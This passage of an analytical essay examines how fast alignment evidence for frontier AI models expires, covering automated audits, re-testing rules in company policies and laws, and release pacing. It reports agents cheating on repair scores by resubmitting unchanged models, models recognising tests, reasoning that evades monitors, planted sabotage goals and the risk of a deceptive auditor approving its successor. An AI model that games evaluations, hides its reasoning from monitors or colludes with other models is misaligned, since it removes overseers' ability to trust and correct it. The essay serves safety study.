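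Anthropic's summary of the work reports that automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and learned from each result. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck. A fair comparison would have given the human researchers the same computers and let them try again. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours to overtake the human researchers.

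A usable repair for a known fault appeared within a day or two, which matters more for revalidation than who would win that race. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) provides further evidence, as it had already used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks with little human help.

However, the repairs also made all ten models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These models still passed, because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A developer would have to run more careful tests before using such a model, and those tests would use up part of the time saved on the repair.

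Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might have succeeded.

The first version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". This describes the evidence better, because somebody had already discovered the fault and built a test for it, which gave the agents a score to improve.

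### Models that recognise the test

Automated audits are less trustworthy if the model can tell it is being audited, and the auditor leaves clues. In the original version of Petri, simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real people do, and some messages were dated before the model's training had ended.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to remove such clues. A second model reads each of the auditor's messages before the model under test sees it, and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. Researchers also rewrote the instructions by hand. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested by a median of 47 per cent.

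The added realism weakened some tests. To make an opportunity for misbehaviour look natural, the researchers moved it later in the conversation and surrounded it with routine material. Some models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and concluded that these models had probably missed the opportunity. An auditor who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the models were better aligned.

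*Improving audit realism with inference time compute* points out that counting remarks also gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The paper's other measure is how often a model, shown an audit transcript beside a real one, mistakes the audit for the real one. If audits were perfectly realistic, this would happen half the time. Anthropic reports that giving Petri's auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the figure from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent in audits for reward hacking. The models cheated about as often as before, which is some evidence that the earlier, less realistic audits of this behaviour were not badly wrong.

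Other behaviours may react differently. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that an automated auditor's success in bringing out a behaviour can depend on the material researchers give it. If a developer improves its audit between two models, it has to run the old model through the new audit before comparing their scores. Petri's third version adds an optional component called Dish, which tests a model inside the software it would use in real work. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so each such improvement could mean that some past results are no longer comparable with new ones.

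### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other models to monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well this works compared with earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, models of this class could evade the monitors under adversarial conditions.

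The finding makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence than it used to be, but it isn't evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in normal use. It comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This affects the audits described above. One of Treutlein's saboteurs wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Without such statements, an auditor has to infer a model's intentions from its actions, which takes more transcripts and more careful reading. Petri 2.0 used remarks in the model's reasoning to measure whether it recognised a test. If models write down less of their reasoning, these remarks will become rarer even when the tests are no more realistic.

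In response, OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model works with tools, and says this takes significant computing power. The monitoring may catch faults that the audit missed, but only after people have started using the model.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Success in these games is useful evidence only if planted faults are about as hard to find as those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues tested part of this assumption. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, which produced 56 models. The behaviours included flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained not to confess by one of two methods.

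An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the ten was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the agent used only ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent when it also had the best additional tool. A run counted as a success even if the other nine guesses were wrong, so these figures don't measure how many false alarms a developer would have to investigate.

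A game's success rate depends heavily on how its designers planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which method of planting a behaviour comes closest to what happens in ordinary training.

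Some evidence suggests that natural faults are harder to find than planted ones. Planting a single behaviour changes a small part of the model and leaves traces that auditors can detect, whereas a natural fault may be more diffuse. Anthropic's audits before release also failed to reveal how severe the misalignment behind its 2026 hacking incidents was. However, the agents did find behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, such as a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss". If natural faults are generally harder to find, a low success rate on planted faults is more informative than a high one, because an auditor that misses most planted faults would probably miss most natural ones too.

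Repeating an audit helps with some faults much more than with others. Sheshadri's basic agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. In one group of models, it identified opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, if the runs are independent, a developer would need 11 of them for an even chance of finding it.

### One generation of models checking the next

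Anthropic already uses its current Claude models to monitor AI agents and help assess new models. Chen and colleagues went further by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early model to 65 per cent on a Petri-based alignment score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

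This is impressive for two and a half days' work, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could have certified Opus 4.8. The score covered only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 was choosing training data to improve that same score. The early version had already received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began. The two models also scored close together on Epoch's index, at 156 and 158, a gap of about 25 days of progress at the rate METR measured at Anthropic.

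A larger gap might be manageable. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. But that problem also has a score that researchers can check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers work that has no such score, like judging whether a set of findings makes a convincing case that a model is safe. It argues that AI systems will make mistakes in this work that people don't notice, partly because training tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the others.

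The same paper warns that models with shared data and training may make the same mistakes. Suppose two auditors each miss a certain fault 30 per cent of the time. Both will miss it 9 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30 per cent of the time if they always fail together, in which case the second audit adds nothing. There is some sign of shared mistakes among Petri's judges, since the two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did. In Chen's main experiment, Opus 4.8 both devised the repairs and checked them for cheating.

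A deliberately deceptive auditor would be worse, because it could approve a successor that shares its aims. Treutlein's game addresses this only for saboteurs that don't hide. Developers can reduce the risk by using judges from several companies and having people read a sample of the transcripts, but this slows the audit.

### Which steps have become shorter

| Step | Evidence | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
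| Building a test for a behaviour someone has described | From over an afternoon to about 15 minutes, on a second attempt | Shorter |
| Running and scoring scenarios | Thousands of transcripts, with agents working in parallel | Shorter |
| Finding a repair for a fault with a good test | Hours for one fault in a small model; about 60 hours for ten in a large one | Shorter |
| Reading flagged transcripts and reaching a verdict | Two hours of an expert's time for five models, in an easy case | Still needs people |
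| Keeping tests realistic | New checks, rewritten instructions, repeat tests of old models | Longer |
| Watching a model do tasks that last days | The task has to run | Not shorter |
| Finding a natural fault that nobody has described | Not timed | No data |
| Inventing a test for a new kind of fault | Not timed | No data |
| Confirming that a repair survives further training | Not tested | No data |
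| Writing and reviewing a safety case | Not tested | No data |

Long tasks may become the largest obstacle. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) limits each audit to 30 auditor messages, too few to reveal a fault that appears only on the third day of a project. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of repairs because each took half an hour to train and the tests were quick. If testing a repair takes several days, researchers can try far fewer. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

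In the earlier 91-day example, each of the three rounds included 14 days of retraining. If automation reduced each retraining to three days, the total would be 58 days, slightly less than the 63 days a five-point buffer would last at Anthropic's recent pace. Testing and auditing would take 49 of those days.

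## Written rules: when companies and laws require re-testing

A developer that can check a model in 58 days still has to decide when to start the next check. If checks take R days and start I days apart, the developer keeps up only when R + I is at most L, the number of days its evidence lasts. R depends on the work involved, but a company can set I in advance with a written rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first policy with such rules in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

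The early policies dealt mainly with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Tests for these capabilities don't show whether a model is aligned. But alignment tests have the same timing problem, and companies have gradually extended their rules to cover evidence about alignment.

### What can set off a new evaluation

Some rules require a new evaluation after a set rise in effective compute. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use, so it can plan the evaluation before the run begins. The rule covers jumps that come from a much larger run or from an algorithm whose value the developer already knows. It doesn't cover gains that need no training, such as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 when it ran with different software. The rule is also hard to apply to new training methods, because the developer has to test the resulting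 model to find out how much extra computation would have given the same improvement.

Other rules require re-testing on a fixed schedule. A check every few months catches the gradual effect of better prompts, new tools and extra fine-tuning, even when no single change counts as a jump. Testers can also plan for it. But if a jump comes a week after one check, nobody has to re-test the model until the next check.

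A rule can instead require re-testing when a model shows a gain in capability. Such a rule covers jumps from any cause and saves testers from re-examining a model that has barely changed. However, it applies only after someone has run tests and noticed the gain, and by then staff may already be using the stronger model. Those tests also have to measure the right thing. They may show no gain if the model has become better at hiding its intentions or underperforms on purpose.

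The remaining option is to require an evaluation before a stage such as internal deployment or public release. This ensures that the model is tested before people are exposed to it, whatever the size of the capability jump. It misses changes between stages, for example during a long training run or when a developer adds tools to a model after release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early policies typically provided for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, which leaves fewer gaps than evaluating at only one of those points.

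### The compute and calendar rules of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's first policy required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The second version, from October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. All three companies have since replaced these documents.

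Comparing the intervals requires a growth rate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two, though only to illustrate what Anthropic means by doubling the rate of progress. If a company triples its computation in a year and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 9-fold. At double that rate of progress, two years of growth happen in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold.

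If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a rule that requires re-testing whenever it has grown by a factor of k will require a test every 365 × log(k)/log(g) days. A rule that requires re-testing every t days allows effective compute to grow by a factor of g^(t/365) between tests. The table treats the three-month and six-month rules as plain calendar intervals.

| Rule | Interval at 9 times a year | Growth between checks | Interval at 81 times a year | Growth between checks |
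|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling | 115 days | 2 times | 58 days | 2 times |
| Every fourfold rise | 230 days | 4 times | 115 days | 4 times |
| Every sixfold rise | 298 days | 6 times | 149 days | 6 times |
| Every three months | 91 days | 1.7 times | 91 days | 3 times |
| Every six months | 183 days | 3 times | 183 days | 9 times |

When progress doubles in speed, a compute trigger halves the time between checks, so the growth between them stays the same. A calendar trigger keeps the time fixed, which allows more growth between checks. Under a six-month rule, the model at the next check would have 3 times the effective compute of the last one at the slower rate, and 9 times at the faster rate.

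A policy with both triggers adjusts somewhat to the pace of growth. If a check is due after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months, whichever comes first, the time limit applies as long as effective compute grows less than 16-fold a year, and the compute trigger applies above that rate. Under Anthropic's original three-month rule, the time limit would have come first at both rates in the table.

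The size of the compute increase that triggers re-testing matters because some abilities appear over a short stretch of training. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that something risky could therefore emerge over a threefold increase or less. A developer that tests at every doubling of compute would examine at least one version partway through a threefold change, but a developer that tests at every fourfold increase could test just before the change began and not again until it was complete. Testing at every sixfold increase could miss even a fivefold change in the same way.

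### How much time the early rules left for the work

Anthropic's first policy also specified a safety buffer. Reaching the dangerous level was supposed to take at least six times the effective compute of a model that passed. The buffer used so far is different because it measures how far alignment evidence can be stretched, but we can still calculate how long a sixfold buffer lasts. If effective compute grows 9 times a year, it lasts 298 days. A developer that starts the next check after three months then has 206 days to finish it, more than twice the 91 days in the earlier example. If effective compute grows 81 times a year, the buffer lasts 149 days and leaves about 58 for the check.

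With the second version's intervals and the same buffer, a developer would have 115 days at the slower rate but only 34 at the faster one. The longer interval would therefore have been acceptable at the old pace of progress but risky at twice that pace.

Anthropic said it extended the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In its review of the first year, reproduced on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The extra days had let its teams improve the tests. According to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had pushed teams to evaluate often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

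This is a reasonable trade if most of the risk comes from weak tests. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic accepted a larger I in the hope of a higher p, the chance that a round of testing reveals a fault. But a six-month interval lengthens the wait without guaranteeing a better test.

The same review found that tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but warned that it might later need numerical predictions. The second version of the policy dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic still wanted to know how much capability growth its evidence could cover, but had no reliable way to measure this.

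### Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, no longer sets an interval in effective compute. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they behave, what protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers internal models if Anthropic decides their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that carries out large-scale research with full autonomy is covered automatically.

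A report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away. Just before the next report comes out, the latest one could describe the models as they stood about 213 days earlier. In that time, effective compute would have grown 3.6 times at the slower of Anthropic's illustrative rates and 13 times at the faster.

Two further rules are meant to cover capability jumps between reports. If Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. Because the comparison is with models Anthropic has analysed, several small improvements can together trigger this rule. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research,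 it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

The 30 days run from that determination, which can come well after staff start using the model. Suppose they start on 1 March and Anthropic makes the determination on 10 April. The analysis is then due on 10 May, 70 days after first use. Anthropic may have tested the model much earlier, since the deadline is for publishing, not testing. But outsiders can't tell from the policy how long Anthropic may take to make the determination.

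Anthropic had already used a rule of this kind for alignment. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February 2026, five days after releasing the model.

Outside review follows a separate timetable. Anthropic sends reviewers a Risk Report within a week of submitting it to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. That is long compared with recent outside testing, but the time is for assessing a report, and the policy doesn't promise reviewers 30 days with each model. Their comments may also arrive after the decisions they concern. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the review before the board sees the report.

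The review is compulsory if the trust requests it, a power the trust gained in April 2026. Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange one only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if progress has reached twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

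METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI, is close to that second threshold. Anthropic could still reasonably dispute having crossed it, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. In July the company also clarified that the threshold concerns the actual rate of progress, so it isn't met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. The actual rate is the right one to use for planning how often to re-test, because it determines how quickly evidence goes out of date.

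### When Anthropic promises to wait

The earlier policies scheduled tests and also restricted training and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

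Anthropic's current policy promises a delay in two cases. The first applies when Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own. It will then delay until its protections match theirs. It may also pause in other circumstances.

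Neither promise depends on whether revalidation has kept up. If a rival is three weeks behind and has weak protections, Anthropic could have badly outdated alignment evidence for its model and no commitment to wait for better evidence. Williams and Freund thought dropping the old commitment made the deployment of models with unacceptable risks more likely. They were less worried than some critics because the old policy had an escape clause if competitors moved ahead, and they had doubted Anthropic would pause.

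Williams and Freund also repeat an argument of Anthropic's that applies to any trigger a company judges for itself. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could bring very expensive protections or a halt, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Having to publish an analysis is much less burdensome, so Anthropic has less reason to avoid it. The weaker consequence may therefore lead to more honest reporting but leave less time for repairs. Williams and Freund were fairly positive about the new reports overall, but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

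### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to levels of capability. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Critical rule covers models that could do damage before release, provided the company recognises the level in time. With Astra, OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence in August 2026. If it had waited for confirmation, work would have continued under the old safeguards for another 25 days.

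That month OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. It was also adding a much faster trigger. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, automated monitors watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an apparent breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored activity. Such a system can stop a model that is misbehaving now, but it gives little warning of one that would misbehave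 only in a future situation.

In September OpenAI went further and proposed a condition on training itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (including training and fine-tuning) and to deploy. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described the full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that unexpected behaviour at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

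*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety rules for AI training. The safety case for a training run has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A member of another team then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If somebody later discovers a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to activate a plan to pause every affected run.

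That last provision is unusual because it responds to an actual failure of the evidence, while compute and calendar rules only estimate when the evidence might have stopped applying. But people can act on a flaw in the argument only after they find it, so the provision works best alongside regular tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports another useful measure, tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and stopping further work if this passes set limits. Such tracking could catch a change that a general capability score would miss.

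How much the safety case limits a jump depends on how often a run needs approval to continue. If approval is needed only at the start and after an incident, a run without incidents could go through several doublings under one safety case. If OpenAI divides the run into short stages, reviewers can examine a checkpoint before each stage. In November OpenAI wrote that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and from there to release. The September guidelines had covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI expects these requirements to slow its releases, which is consistent with the reviews being more than a formality.

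OpenAI has also proposed a way to define thresholds across the industry. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes a plan in which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before continuing development. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. A developer can calculate perplexity for a checkpoint quickly, so it could notice some gains before slower tests finish. But better perplexity doesn't show which new abilities a model has gained, and the proposal doesn't specify the thresholds.

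### Timing duties in law

Williams and Freund write that company policies provided a foundation for the EU's rules, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for their legal duties, so changing a voluntary policy does not necessarily change what the law requires. When it introduced its legal document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

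The EU's Code of Practice sets a benchmark of 20 business days for testing and also leads companies to revisit their reports on models already in use. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. This second duty covers changes between the six-month reviews, when a developer can make a released model much stronger, but it depends on the developer recognising the change.

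California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. At Anthropic's illustrative rates, effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.7 or 3 between reports, compared with 3 or 9 over six months. But quarterly reports don't guarantee quarterly testing, since a company could describe tests it ran earlier.

The laws also cover some models before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its legal risk assessments to externally deployed models and, in some cases, to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. This is the most important internal case for alignment. Even so, a quarterly schedule would be slow for a company progressing as quickly as METR found Anthropic to be. With the five-point buffer used earlier, evidence at that pace would expire after 63 days, four weeks before the next quarterly report was due.

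## The dispute over how fast to develop and release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, at intervals of 45, 39 and 21 days. The EU's Code of Practice calls 20 business days of testing appropriate, which is about 28 calendar days. To finish that testing before Opus 5.5's release, testers would have had to start on 25 August, a week before Fable 5.1 came out, and would have had two unreleased models to examine that week. If each review included a repair and a second full test, as in the earlier example, it would take 70 days, and reviews of Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 would all have been under way in mid-July.

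The actual intervals were even shorter, because these dates leave out Anthropic's mid-priced models. Claude Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June, splitting the 45-day interval into 21 and 24 days (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). In February, the company had made two major launches in less than two weeks (Help Net Security, *Claude Sonnet 4.6 launches with improved coding and expanded developer tools*, 2026).

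The pace has since slowed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, 48 days after Opus 5.5. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. It had also delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

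### When overlapping reviews do harm

Overlapping reviews do little harm when the models are nearly the same. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards against misuse, so a single alignment review can cover both, although testers still have to check each set of safeguards. Overlap is also manageable when each model has its own review team and neither review depends on the other's results.

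Releasing a model before the review of its predecessor is finished does harm when the results of that review should have changed the new model. Suppose a developer releases the successor on day 21, and on day 28 testers discover that a training environment used for both models taught the first one to cheat. The developer then has two models to repair, and customers are already using both. The same problem arises earlier if the unchecked model helped to build or test the successor.

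### Few large steps or many small ones

A developer can reduce what is at stake in each review by taking smaller steps, but every review has some fixed overhead. In an invented example, a developer wants to raise capability 16-fold, which is four doublings. It divides the growth into k equal steps and pauses after each one to check the result. Each check takes 14 days of preparation plus 20 days for every doubling it covers, so the checks take 14k + 80 days in total. The last column adds the training time, assuming capability doubles every 89 days during training.

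| Checks | Largest unchecked step | Days per check | Total checking | Checking and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times | 94 | 94 days | 450 days |
| 2 | 4 times | 54 | 108 days | 464 days |
| 4 | 2 times | 34 | 136 days | 492 days |
| 8 | 1.4 times | 24 | 192 days | 548 days |

Running four checks instead of one adds 42 days, or about 9 per cent, to the project and reduces the largest unchecked step from 16-fold to 2-fold. Running eight adds another 56 days but reduces that step only to 1.4-fold. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few added checks.

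Checking takes up a larger share of development time when progress is fast. If capability doubles every 30 days, the developer spends more time checking than training, with 136 days for four checks and 120 for training. Automation helps if it shortens the preparation. With 3 days of preparation per check instead of 14, eight checks take 104 days in total and a single check takes 83.

The example probably understates how long testing takes after a large step. It assumes that, apart from preparation, checking four doublings takes four times as long as checking one. But a model 16 times as capable may do things that no existing test covers, so testers would first have to invent new tests.

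### Releasing small improvements often

People who favour frequent releases can point to this arithmetic and to what developers learn from use. Limited use of OpenAI's long-horizon model revealed faults that the company's tests had missed. Barnett and colleagues expect the same process to make AI safer generally. Frequent releases also keep public models close to the best internal ones, so outside researchers can study models near the frontier.

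Elon Musk has suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from public release, though he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would limit misuse by the public, but staff would be working with ever-stronger models that few outsiders had seen, and the public would eventually get a larger jump in capability.

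However, releasing a model every three weeks leaves at most three weeks to learn from each one before the next, and faults in long tasks may take longer to appear. Small steps can also hide a gradual decline in safety. Anthropic described Sonnet 4.6 as at least as safe as its other recent models. This kind of comparison is normal and useful, but if a test can't detect a 5 per cent rise in misbehaviour, eight successive models could each pass while misbehaviour rises by 48 per cent overall. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each model with one from at least a year earlier.

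### Holding each stage until the evidence is in

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company should work out how fast it can advance safely with its current processes, and promise not to go faster. The inequality gives one way to calculate that speed. The single team in the earlier example needed its evidence to last at least 182 days, which, with a buffer of 4, requires a doubling time of at least 91 days. A developer with a shorter doubling time would slow down until it reached 91 days.

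Anthropic has begun with a simpler rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before letting the model help with research on future models, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The rule has the advantage of covering internal use.

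Fourteen days is half of the Code's 20 business days (four weeks) and much shorter than the revalidations calculated so far, at 58, 70 and 91 days. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Sixty days would be enough for the shortest of those revalidations, and 90 days would be one day too few for the longest.

The short wait also does little to slow research, because researchers keep using older models in the meantime. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic's models gain about one point on its capability index in 14 days, so the rule leaves Anthropic's researchers with only a slightly weaker assistant during the wait. Over 60 to 90 days the models gain five to seven points, about the same as the jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview.

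A waiting period also ends on a fixed date, whatever the tests have found, unless somebody has the authority to extend it. The capability thresholds OpenAI has proposed have no such date. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes OpenAI's essay on these thresholds, which the company published on the same day as Amodei's announcement. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

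Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI doesn't say who would verify that companies respect the thresholds, or what would happen if a company didn't. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the proposed measure, perplexity, is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those techniques produced the o1-preview jump, so a threshold based on perplexity alone might have missed it.

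The usual objection to holding a stage is that the careful developer falls behind its competitors. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position. Forethought allows an exception if keeping the promise would put the company behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, much as Anthropic's current pledge to delay depends on its lead. The word "demonstrably" is important because if companies can rely on their own impressions of each other, several may decide that their rivals are less cautious, and none of them will wait.

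### Slowing the whole industry together

In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that chief executives and chief scientists were among the signatories, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

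The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reads it as a request to prepare a mechanism. Fortune (2026) found its wording careful and slightly vague.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

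He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Under this pacing, which he distinguishes from a halt, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

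Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show faults such as deception. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment.

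Amodei expects researchers to develop better tests and training methods by studying models that misbehave. The time needed for that work is a better argument for delay than testing time alone, because repeating the same tests may never reveal a fault. Soares and Yudkowsky would answer that the faults that matter most may not appear in the models researchers study.

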